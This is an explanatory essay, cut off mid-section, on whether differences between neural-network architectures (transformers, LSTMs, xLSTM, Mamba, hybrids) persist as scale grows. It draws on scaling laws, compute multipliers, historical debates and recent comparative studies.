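# Whether architectural differences between AI systems persist or wash out as the systems improve

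## What does it mean for a difference between AI systems to persist?

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Developers choose different structures for their systems, train them on different data and spend very different sums on computing. The systems have become far more capable over the past decade, and it isn't obvious how that affects these initial differences. A design that was bad at some kind of problem might stay bad at it however large the system gets. Or the initial differences might stop mattering, so that all strong systems end up good and bad at the same things.

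Predicting which AI systems will be useful for which tasks, including scientific discovery, requires some view on whether their architectural differences will persist. But people who argue about this often mean different things by "difference" and "persist", and defining the terms resolves some of the disagreement.

### Architecture, training recipe and scale

A network's architecture is its fixed structure, which includes how its parts connect and what operations they perform but not the numbers it learns. Two designs for processing text will serve as a running example. Both take in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token.

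A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each step it replaces the summary with a new one that combines the old summary and the new token. Anything from page one that will matter on page fifty has to be kept in that summary. A transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, keeps a separate record for every token so far. To predict the next token, it weights each earlier token by its relevance at that point and takes a weighted mix of their records. This mechanism, called attention, lets a network retrieve an exact name from far back in a document, but the memory it needs grows with the text.

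A design's inductive bias is what makes some things easy for it to learn and others hard, before it has seen any data. In theory, a recurrent network leans towards keeping a running tally and a transformer towards looking things up. One way to make the idea more precise comes from *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which lets some of a transformer's basic operations adapt to one dataset, then trains the resulting architecture on other datasets. Its performance on them measures whether two tasks benefit from the same inductive bias.

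The training recipe is everything about training other than architecture and size: the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the stages. Developers normally begin with pretraining, the largest stage, which uses general data. In post-training, they then use imitation and reinforcement learning to shape the system's behaviour and skills. Scale is how much computation and data go into a model and how many parameters it has.

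Two chatbots from rival companies usually differ in architecture, training recipe and scale, so a lasting difference between them is little evidence of an effect of architecture. To isolate that effect, a researcher has to train a recurrent network and a transformer on the same text, with the same optimizer and the same amount of computation, and then compare them.

Researchers mostly compare the loss, the error measure that training reduces. For text prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39, and at one in two the loss would be about 0.69. As scale grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. The formula researchers fit to this curve, usually a power law, is called a scaling law.

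### Level and profile

Suppose, as an invented example, that the recurrent network scores 90 on a test of keeping count and 60 on a test of looking things up, while the transformer scores 60 and 90. Both average 75, so they have reached the same level, but their capability profiles (their patterns of relative strengths and weaknesses) are opposite. Now suppose the recurrent network scores 40 and 70, and the transformer still scores 60 and 90. Their profiles match, but the recurrent network's level is lower. It now resembles an earlier version of the transformer and might need only more computation to catch up.

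People often treat these two questions as one, I suspect because the loss is a single number and looks like a summary of everything. But it's an average, so it can hide a large difference on a small part of the text. If chemistry makes up a thousandth of the training text, a network whose loss on chemistry is worse by 0.5, a large gap, has an overall loss only 0.0005 worse. A tiny improvement on newspaper prose would cancel that out. Two networks can therefore have equal losses while one of them is nearly useless to a chemist.

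A commenter on *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?*, a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gave an extreme example of this, a model that estimates the probability that each passage comes from its training data. When the estimate falls below one in 100,000, the model puts 99% of its probability on a nonsense token. Otherwise it predicts normally. If its estimates are well calibrated, the rule will misfire on training text only about once in 100,000 passages. Each misfire divides the probability of the right token by a hundred, which adds about 4.6 to the loss there, so the average loss rises by about 0.00005. That increase would be too small to notice on a training curve, but the model would produce gibberish on unfamiliar text.

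Real models may not do this, but the example shows that models with near-perfect loss can still behave very differently, and that they can differ most on inputs that are rare in the training data. Unsolved research problems are among the rarest of these inputs.

### Three patterns a gap can follow

The level question can be made exact. Write the scaling law as

L = A·C^(−g)

where L is the loss and C is the computation that goes into training. The coefficient A sets how high the curve starts and the exponent g sets how fast it falls. All the numbers that follow are invented, and C is in arbitrary units.

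If two designs share an exponent of 0.10 but one has a coefficient 10% higher, that weaker design needs enough extra computation to lower its loss by a factor of 1.1 to match the other. Loss falls as the tenth root of computation, so the weaker design needs 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as much. This number is the compute multiplier, the ratio of the computation the two designs need to reach the same loss. It doesn't depend on C, so it is the same for a small experiment as for the largest training run.

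If the exponents differ, the multiplier grows with computation. Suppose two designs have the same coefficient but exponents of 0.12 and 0.10. When the better design has used computation C, the weaker one needs C^1.2 to match it, so the multiplier is C^0.2, which is about 16 at C = 10^6 and 100 at C = 10^10. A difference of 0.02 in the exponent may seem negligible in a small experiment, but it can determine which design people eventually use.

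The remaining possibility is that the gap shrinks, but the simple formula can't make it close and stay closed. Every power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and two different straight lines can stay parallel, spread apart or cross, but they can't merge. If the design with the 10% higher coefficient also has the better exponent, 0.12 against 0.10, the lines cross at a C of about 117, and that design is ahead from then on. For the difference to wash out, at least one line must bend. This happens, for example, if the weaker design's 10% disadvantage decays with computation, in proportion to C^(−0.1).

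| Pattern | Invented rule | Multiplier at C = 10^6 | Multiplier at C = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Equal exponents, coefficient 10% higher | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Growing | Equal coefficients, exponents 0.12 and 0.10 | 16 | 100 |
| Shrinking | Equal exponents, 10% handicap that decays | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Whether a difference seems to persist depends on which quantity is measured. In the constant case, the difference in loss between the two designs falls from 0.10·A at C = 1 to 0.01·A at C = 10^10. Someone plotting the losses might therefore report that the designs converge, even though the less efficient one still costs 2.6 times as much to train to the same loss. Real text is also partly unpredictable, so fitted laws usually add a constant that no amount of training removes, which makes the two losses look even closer.

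The gap in loss between two designs can shrink while the multiplier between them does not. The next section covers measured exponents for real architectures.

### Why scores near the maximum mislead

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, have a similar problem in a worse form, because a score can't go above 100%.

Suppose one system's odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are always about 2.7 times another's. When the weaker system scores 50% on a benchmark, the stronger scores 73%. If both then improve their odds by the same factor until the weaker scores 98.2%, the stronger scores 99.3%. The lead has shrunk from 23 points to about one, though the ratio of their odds hasn't changed. On a 500-question test, that is roughly nine wrong answers against three, a difference that a few ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key could hide.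 On a harder test, the gap would be wide again.

High scores can also hide differences in systems' profiles of strengths and weaknesses. If two systems score 99% on every test, neither has a visible weak spot. Systems also look identical on a test so hard that they all score near zero. Test results therefore support a claim that models are becoming alike only if the tests still leave room for the models to differ.

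### Where the question came from

The argument goes back at least to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a single AI might improve itself very quickly and leave every competitor behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. Early on, Hanson listed factors that affect how much competing products vary in quality. He thought they vary more when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and less when competitors share standards or information leaks between them. Yudkowsky proposed adding that competitors vary more when their designs differ more. Both were discussing differences in level, meaning who wins and by how much.

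They also disagreed about where ability comes from. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, from 2011, Hanson cited Doug Lenat, who had written Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had concluded that the main obstacle was mental content, not architecture, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He went on to build Cyc, a vast store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that removing even a little of the human architecture leaves something that cannot compete at all. Chimpanzees have some skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but there is no field of science in which they do better than people because they have a similar architecture and more relevant content.

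A human brain is around three times the size of a chimpanzee's and also has a different architecture, so this comparison can't show whether scale or architecture explains the difference in ability.

Neither man described what happened next. Little was built on Cyc, and the systems that succeeded got their content by training on enormous amounts of ordinary text. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 attempt to score the debate's predictions, puts Hanson slightly ahead, but its commenters dispute the scoring on almost every point. The debate is hard to score partly because training blurs the distinction between content and architecture. A trained network learns from data both facts and much of the machinery for using them, and a programmer in the 1980s would have called that machinery architecture.

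The best-known statement about what lasts is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). It argues that researchers have kept building human knowledge into their systems and that this has always helped for a while, but general methods that exploit more computation have always won in the end. In chess, massive search beat programs full of expert understanding in 1997, and Go followed the same course some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

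Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues that knowledge of a particular field loses its advantage as computation grows. People often cite the essay as if it had shown that design doesn't matter, but the hand-built methods in its examples start ahead, level off and then lose. Such a crossing is a lasting difference between designs, with the lead reversed. Sutton even grants that the winning networks in computer vision kept some built-in structure, namely convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in an image) and certain invariances. The essay says little about differences between two general-purpose learners, such as a transformer and a recurrent network.

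James Betker went much further in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), written after almost a year of training image and other generative models at OpenAI. He reported that, with enough parameters and training time, pretty much every model trained on the same dataset ends up at the same point. For example, he said that large convolutional image generators produced the same pictures as ones built on transformers. On this view, architecture and optimizer are only ways of delivering computation efficiently. In the terms used above, a difference in architecture could act as a compute multiplier but would have no lasting effect on the profile.

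Betker saw many unpublished training runs, which gives the claim some weight. But the post contains no measurements, and "the same images" is a judgement by eye, which would miss the kind of difference on rare inputs that raises loss by 0.0005. The claim also assumes the same dataset, so it doesn't predict convergence between companies that train on different data. If anything, it suggests that their models will differ.

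The phrase "wash out" comes from a comment on the same LessWrong post that contained the gibberish example. *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?* argues that to predict what the model will write about Julius Caesar, one should study Shakespeare and Roman politics rather than transformers. The commenter agreed, writing that current architectures are all much alike and that their inductive biases "wash out at what is, in absolute terms, quite small scales", meaning budgets of millions to billions of dollars. The commenter added that most of what they knew about transformers could have been replaced with mislabelled facts about recurrent networks with little damage.

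The comment's author is almost certainly the independent writer Gwern Branwen. The commenter refers to their earlier writing on "the scaling hypothesis", the title of a well-known essay by Branwen. They also boast of having predicted that generative adversarial networks (GANs) would work well once somebody scaled them up, which is the thesis of *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, on Branwen's site.

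GANs generate images by training two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Researchers dropped GANs around 2020, largely because they believed this training was unstable. In an essay, Branwen points out that the instability had faded with scale. BigGAN, a large GAN, trained without collapsing on a dataset about 300 times bigger than the usual one. A volunteer group that included Branwen saw the same on about 110 million images, though a bug kept the image quality mediocre. This is decent evidence that one flaw of one architecture went away with more data, but it doesn't show that GANs match their rivals with the same compute. Branwen concedes that nobody had published a scaling law for any GAN.

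Branwen's claim is also narrower than the phrase people remember. It covers only designs that already pass signals cleanly through many layers, which many designs fail to do. Branwen is the person most associated with the idea that differences wash out, but is nearly certain, in the same comment, that hugely superior architectures exist and that no one has found them yet. These would have better exponents as well as better coefficients.

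### A test with bacteria

All of these are interpretations of history or reports from experience. A cleaner test would put systems with different pasts through the same further development and measure how much of their later variation still depends on where each one started, as biologists did in 1995.

Travisano and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, started with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had evolved separately on the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations. They took one clone from each population, used it to found three new populations, and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. At the start, the clones grew about equally well on glucose but very unequally on maltose.

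Having three copies of each founder makes it possible to separate chance from history. Populations with the same founder can differ from one another only by chance, because different mutations happened to arise in them. If populations with different founders differ by more than that, the excess is due to history. Any shift that all 36 share is adaptation to the new sugar.

History had almost no lasting effect on fitness, meaning how fast a population grows in competition with a reference strain. The populations with the least fit founders improved the most, and by the end it made little difference which founder a population came from. In the same populations, history and chance had a much stronger effect on cell size, which is only weakly tied to fitness.

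The same approach applies fairly directly to AI. Fitness corresponds to the loss, which training constantly pushes down, and cell size corresponds to any ability that barely affects the loss, like the chemistry in the example above. A researcher would train several architectures on the same data, with several random starts for each, and split up the variation in loss and in each task's score by source. The researcher should also report the amount of variation, not just each source's share, since architecture could account for 80% of a difference too small to matter. If neural networks behave like the bacteria, levels should converge sooner than profiles.

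The analogy is imperfect because the bacteria could mutate any part of what they had inherited, while a network's architecture stays fixed throughout its training. This difference counts against convergence. A recurrent network can learn to use its summary of earlier tokens better, but training can't give it a transformer's record of every token.

The twelve founders were also close relatives, only 2,000 generations from a common ancestor. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) reviews the experiments that followed and finds that repeatable outcomes are common, at least when they are defined broadly. Different populations often change the same genes, even if the mutations differ. But as lineages accumulate differences, selection becomes less able to make them converge, and history has more effect. Both findings are reasons to be careful when comparing AI systems.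 Models can have similar average scores and still fail on different questions. And a result from two similar variants of the transformer may not hold for a transformer and a design that shares very little with it.

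## Do different architectures improve at the same rate?

Closely related architectures mostly improve at the same rate. The changes developers have made to the transformer since 2017 seem to save a roughly fixed proportion of the computation, whatever the size of the training run. The switch from older recurrent networks to transformers seems to have saved a larger proportion in larger runs. In the scaling law L = A·C^(−g), where L is the loss and C is the training computation, the later refinements changed the coefficient A, while the switch to transformers also changed the exponent g. However, the evidence for a change in g comes from very small models, and some newer recurrent networks don't fit the pattern.

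### The older view

For several years, the usual view was that a better design could change only the coefficient. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured how error in several fields falls as training data grows. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) offered a reason why different architectures might improve at the same rate. An image contains thousands of pixel values, but realistic images vary in a much smaller number of independent ways, d. A network interpolates between its training examples, so its error depends on how far a new example lies from the nearest training example. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times as many if d is 2 and about 1,000 times if d is 10. If the loss is proportional to the fourth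 power of the distance, as it typically is when a network approximates a smooth curve with straight pieces, it falls as D^(−4/d), where D is the number of examples and the exponent has no term for the architecture.

The formula worked well when Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate another network and chose d themselves. The match was less clear on real image datasets. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent but merging the categories didn't, which fits the idea that the inputs determine the exponent. But the exponent also rose with network width, up to a point, so architecture had some influence.

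Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found much bigger differences. They trained over 100 models, covering ten architectures and between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, on the same text. The ordinary transformer improved fastest as computation increased, although it wasn't the best at every size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, was slightly ahead at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.45 against 2.47, but behind at the largest, with 1.55 against 1.49. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, improved little at larger sizes. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters lowered its loss from 2.23 to 2.16, while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

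I would not read those slopes as exponents. Each is based on three to five model sizes, and every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of size. Tay and colleagues also admit they scaled their largest mixture of experts badly. Such comparisons generally have this problem, because people know how to tune large transformers, and a design nobody has learned to tune at scale will appear to have a bad exponent.

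### Retraining the old designs

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results for 231 language models to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Extrapolated over nine years, that is a reduction by a factor of about 22,000. They estimated that the transformer contributed a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

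Their preferred formula gives all architectures the same exponents, which more or less amounts to assuming that the transformer's advantage is constant. Formulas in which the exponents change over time fitted the data about equally well. It is hard to tell from historical results which kind of formula is right, because new designs and bigger budgets arrived together.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore trained old and new designs side by side. They began with ablations, which means changing one component at a time and measuring how much computation the model then needs to reach the same loss. They did this on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

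- Normalizing the numbers before each layer's main operation instead of after it saved a factor of 1.87.
- The optimizer AdamW beat plain gradient descent by a factor of 1.67.
- A newer way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer) saved a factor of 1.17.
- The schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made less than 5% difference.

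Undoing four of the post-2017 changes together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicted 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T. Components suit the designs they come from, so undoing changes one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

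They then trained a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer with those four changes undone, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), each at a range of sizes. The LSTM was the leading recurrent design before 2017 and uses learned gates to control what stays in its running summary. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that no amount of training could bring the loss below 1.9, so they subtracted 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the rest.

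| Design | Coefficient | Exponent | Growth in its compute multiplier for each tenfold increase in the modern transformer's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | (baseline) |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 1.1 times |
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 2.4 times |

The last column follows from the ratios of the exponents. Six years of refinements to the transformer barely changed the exponent. Even if the difference of 0.004 is real, computation would have to grow more than a millionfold for the multiplier to double, while the LSTM's multiplier more than doubles with every tenfold increase.

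How much better transformers are than LSTMs depends on the loss or compute budget at which they are compared. To reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible part, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. At 2.5 above, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves put the gap at about 77 times for 2017 compute budgets and imply a gap of hundreds of times for those of 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that efficiency gains that grow with scale explain most of the historical progress. They account for a total gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. In logarithmic terms, 88% of it comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to transformers and a later correction to how developers divide computation between model size and data. Measured progress therefore depends on the baseline. If developers train the same transformer design with more computation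 each year, its efficiency appears to improve relative to LSTMs but not relative to another transformer of the same design.

### How far to trust the LSTM result

The fits are tight, with an uncertainty of at most 0.001 in each exponent, but the experiments are tiny. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. The biggest run used around 2 × 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the 2023 figure extrapolates compute by nearly five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, their estimate of the total saving ranged from 485 to about 36,000 times.

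The LSTM was also unusual in that most of its parameters stored the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the vocabulary table takes up about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. Only a little over a million do recurrent processing, while the largest transformer has some 16 million parameters outside its table. The LSTM also had one layer at every size, whereas the transformers got deeper as they grew. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results, so they didn't simply pick a weak baseline, but there are other ways to build a deep recurrent network than stacking two plain layers.

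The training settings differed too. Both designs were trained on passages of 128 tokens, but the LSTM's error signal travelled back only 32 tokens, which makes it harder to learn to retain information for longer than that. But 128 tokens is very short by current standards, and transformers are best at using distant context. Longer passages could widen the gap or narrow it.

I trust the direction of the result more than its size. LSTMs of the kind people used in 2017 did fall further behind as they grew, at least within the range of the experiments, but a multiplier in the hundreds is a guess about models that nobody has trained.

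### An argument that the exponents are fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a theory of why changes to the transformer would leave the exponent alone. It is a position paper, and they call its main claim a hypothesis. They split the loss into three terms that shrink and a constant that doesn't:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is the amount of training (roughly, the number of steps weighted by their size), m is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), and ℓ is its number of layers. L₀ is the irreducible loss, and the c's are coefficients that can depend on the architecture and the data. Each exponent has a separate explanation.

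**Training time.** A language model's last step is softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. When the next token is nearly certain, as it often is, the correct distribution has a sharp peak, and the training signal weakens as the model approaches it. In earlier work, Liu and Gore found that this part of the loss then falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is training time, regardless of the details of the data. Halving it therefore takes eight times as much training.

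A model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap and interfere. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, where m is the model's width (its number of dimensions), so doubling the width halves the interference.

**Depth.** Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers make small, similar adjustments rather than building on one another like steps in a chain of reasoning. If the layers' errors are independent, they average out as they would in repeated measurements, and the squared error falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

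The rest is algebra. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, and the best shape keeps width proportional to depth. N then grows as the cube of the width, so the width and depth terms together fall as N^(−1/3). If the size of the steps and the amount of text per step stay the same, training time is proportional to the number of tokens D, so the first term falls as D^(−1/3). Computation is about 6ND, and the best way to spend it is to increase N and D in proportion, each as C^(1/2). Putting this into either term gives

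L − L₀ ∝ C^(−1/6)

which means that halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much computation. Under this theory, a better activation function or form of attention can change the c's, and so the compute multiplier, but the power of one sixth stays.

Liu and Gore test the formula on three families of transformers that other people had trained. Pythia is a set of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary freely for four of these, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to a third. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker, because Liu and Gore fit three constants to only six models. Chinchilla, a family that DeepMind trained to study scaling, covers more shapes and sizes. Its data exponent was 0.28 in the original analysis and 0.37 in a later replication, on either side of a third. In the third family, Farseer, width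 and depth always grow together, so it can test only their combined effect. The best loss for each compute budget C followed C^(−1/6) in both Chinchilla and Farseer.

That is decent support for the formula as a description of large transformers, but much weaker support for the claim that architecture can't change the exponents, because all three families have much the same architecture. Most of the fits also fix the exponents in advance and adjust only the coefficients, so they show that an exponent of one third is compatible with the data but don't rule out other values.

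The main rival view is that the exponents come from the data, as in Bahri and colleagues' theory. Some facts and skills appear in text far more often than others, and a model learns the common ones first. The remaining loss then depends on how quickly frequency falls off among the rare ones. Liu and Gore cite a calculation from the statistics of language that predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19. They say this matches the early part of training but not the later part, when the exponent rises to about a third. They suggest that both theories could be right at different stages, with the data setting the exponent while the model's predictions are still vague and softmax setting it once they become sharp.

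### Do the two papers conflict?

At first sight, different architectures seem to improve at different rates. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of 0.167 for computation, while Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for a modern transformer. Halving the reducible loss would take 64 times as much computation with the first exponent and about 1,700 times as much with the second.

Scale may explain the difference. Liu and Gore's formula applies to large, well-trained models, and they left the two smallest Pythia models out of their width and depth fits. Every model that Gundlach and colleagues trained is smaller than the smallest Pythia. If small models are still in the stage where the data determines the exponent, and the exponents for model size and data are similar, the exponent for computation should be about half of 0.14 to 0.19, or 0.07 to 0.095. That is very near what Gundlach and colleagues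 found. But other work they cite also got values around 0.1, and the original Chinchilla study got 0.154 on different data with a different way of splitting text into tokens, so scale may not fully explain the difference.

The two papers mostly agree about the effect of architecture. Both say that modifying a transformer changes its coefficient but barely changes its exponent. The LSTM counts against Liu and Gore's account only if it belongs to the same class as transformers, and they expect there to be other classes with different exponents.

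It may not fall outside, however, because an LSTM language model also ends in a softmax and has to fit many concepts into a limited width. The clearest difference from the transformers is depth, since the LSTM had only one layer. In Liu and Gore's formula, widening a one-layer network or training it longer doesn't reduce its depth term. If something similar holds for recurrent networks, part of the LSTM's loss stayed constant, and a power law fitted to the total loss would look too shallow. The low exponent could then come from having one layer rather than from recurrence. But when Gundlach and colleagues let the irreducible loss vary, the LSTM's came out close to 1.9, like the transformers', although a constant term should have raised it. With models this small, I doubt that the fit could detect the difference.

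Training deep recurrent networks at a much larger scale would help settle it, and people have since done this with newer designs.

### Newer recurrent designs

xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that stacks many layers and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared it with a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using the same data and training recipe for both designs. The largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly 400,000 times as many as the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

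xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget, across more than four orders of magnitude. If it had the old LSTM's exponent, its multiplier would have grown about fiftyfold over that range, and it would almost certainly have fallen behind. So recurrence on its own doesn't seem to doom a network to a worse exponent.

xLSTM leads because it takes less compute to train than a transformer of the same size, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best model for each budget, the two designs fell close to a single line relating loss to number of parameters, meaning that an xLSTM was about as good as a transformer of the same size. But the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length, while the compute needed for a recurrent step doesn't depend on it. The lead therefore depends on the length of the passages, which was 8,192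 tokens in the main comparison, and on how much compute the transformer's attention needs. Many newer transformers use forms of attention that need less.

These results call for caution because Beck and colleagues include xLSTM's developers, and the shared recipe was one they had designed for xLSTM. They report that exponents stay constant, but they mean that xLSTM's exponent is the same whether a model trains on few or many tokens per parameter, which doesn't show that xLSTM and the transformer share an exponent.

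State-space models, of which Mamba is the best-known family, look similar. They also carry a fixed-size memory forward, updating it with a simple linear rule at each token. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba 2 and a transformer with about a billion parameters each. On the same 60 billion tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.750 and Mamba's was 2.758, but Mamba used 18% less computation. With equal computation, Mamba had a slightly lower loss than the transformer, at 2.736.

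Hybrids, which combine attention with Mamba's memory, beat both pure transformers and pure Mamba models. With the same amount of data, a model with equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers had a lower loss than the transformer, by 0.032 at 350 million parameters and by 0.025 at a billion. The lead shrank, but so did the total loss. If the irreducible loss here is also around 1.9, the hybrid's lead was about 3% of the reducible loss at both sizes. A better coefficient with the same exponent would produce that pattern, but two sizes are far too few to establish it.

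The designs are still improving. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports a 1.5-billion-parameter state-space model that beats a transformer by 2.2 percentage points on a set of language tasks, and Mamba 2 by 1.9. This comparison covers only one model size, so it doesn't show whether the designs improve at different rates as they get larger.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces some of a network's layers with several alternatives, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without using more computation per token. Bae and colleagues added eight experts, plus one that every token uses, to each of their designs. The loss fell by 0.094 in the transformer, 0.085 in Mamba and about 0.08 in the two hybrids.

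The gain was strikingly similar in such different networks. Again assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9, the transformer's improvement is roughly equivalent to increasing computation by a factor of about 2 with Liu and Gore's exponent, or 3.5 with Gundlach and colleagues'. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that the gain was no more than a factor of about 2.

It is less clear whether the factor grows with scale. Liu and Gore predict that experts change only the coefficients. Tay and colleagues found a much shallower slope for their mixture of experts, but that estimate includes the large model they had scaled badly. Bae and colleagues tested only one size. Developers have been finding better ways to increase the number of experts as models grow, and Gundlach and colleagues note that this could make the gain depend on scale even if adding a fixed number of experts doesn't.

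The set of architectures available to compare is also biased toward those that do well at small scale, because researchers usually try a new architecture on small models and drop it if it loses. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, the LSTM has the lower coefficient, and the transformer overtakes it at around 10^13 operations. That is well below the range they fitted, so the exact figure is unreliable, but another design with a better exponent could take until 10^20 operations to overtake its rival, and most academic groups would never see it win.

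## At equal loss, do different architectures have the same strengths?

At equal loss, different architectures mostly have the same strengths on short tasks. A transformer and a state-space model trained to the same loss on the same text tend to do about equally well on standard benchmark questions. They can still differ a lot on tasks such as finding one detail in a very long document, because performance on these tasks depends heavily on one part of the design but barely affects the average loss.

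### Models on a line

The best evidence that different architectures have similar strengths comes from a method that researchers first used on image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line*, from 2021, and several related papers compared classifiers' accuracy on images like those in their training data with their accuracy on images from other sources. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, most classifiers fell near a single line. A better architecture raised both accuracies together and rarely moved a classifier off the line.

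Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied the idea to language models, using losses instead of accuracies. For each model they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on benchmark questions. Both losses fall as a model trains, and its points trace a curve:

L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on general text and L_y is the loss on the benchmarks. E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses for models trained on the same data, and K and κ are fitted constants. The equation is a shifted power law, which is a power law after subtracting a constant from each loss.

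Ordinary scaling laws lead to the same formula. Suppose that L_x − E_x = a·C^(−g) and L_y − E_y = b·C^(−h). Solving the first equation for the computation C and substituting the result into the second gives the curve above, with κ = h/g and no dependence on C. So if one design differs from another only in needing half the computation for the same results, its models move along the same curve faster. If the curve itself shifts between designs, models with the same general loss have different benchmark losses.

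Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a transformer (a version of Meta's Llama) and Mamba, each with about 420 million parameters, on three datasets: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text), and the Pile (a mixture that includes code and scientific papers). They saved copies of each model throughout training and added models released by others, for a total of more than 6,000. To find the effect of one factor, they compared models that matched in the others. For example, they changed the architecture but kept the same data and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

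Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Changing the architecture hardly moved it, and neither did changing the model's size, the length of the training passages or the learning rate. The models in this table each trained on about 8 billion tokens, and they have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, which none of them trained on:

| Training data | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | PIQA (physical common sense) | MMLU (academic subjects) |
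|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |

Switching architecture changed the PIQA loss by at most 0.04, while switching the training data changed it by about 0.4. Regardless of architecture, training on the Pile gave better results on MMLU, and training on C4 gave better results on the other two tests. The average over five benchmarks lies between 4.68 and 4.78 for all four models, so even the effect of the data is not apparent from the average alone.

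This is close to James Betker's claim that models trained on the same dataset end up at the same point, but is backed by measurements. However, the models were small and trained on passages of at most about 3,000 tokens. The study measured loss on the correct answers to short questions, which can improve long before a model can answer them. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Models this weak don't have many strengths to compare, and the study included no long tasks. It also compares only two basic designs, because two of its three architectures, Llama and GPT, are transformers and the third is Mamba. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures probably wouldn't behave differently, because these three cover the main types.

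In their results, the transformer had a slightly lower loss on the Pile, by 0.08 to 0.17, in all four comparisons where the models trained on other data. One possible reason is that the transformer is better at copying, since the Pile's code and technical writing often repeat exact names.

### Why a fixed-size memory can't copy everything

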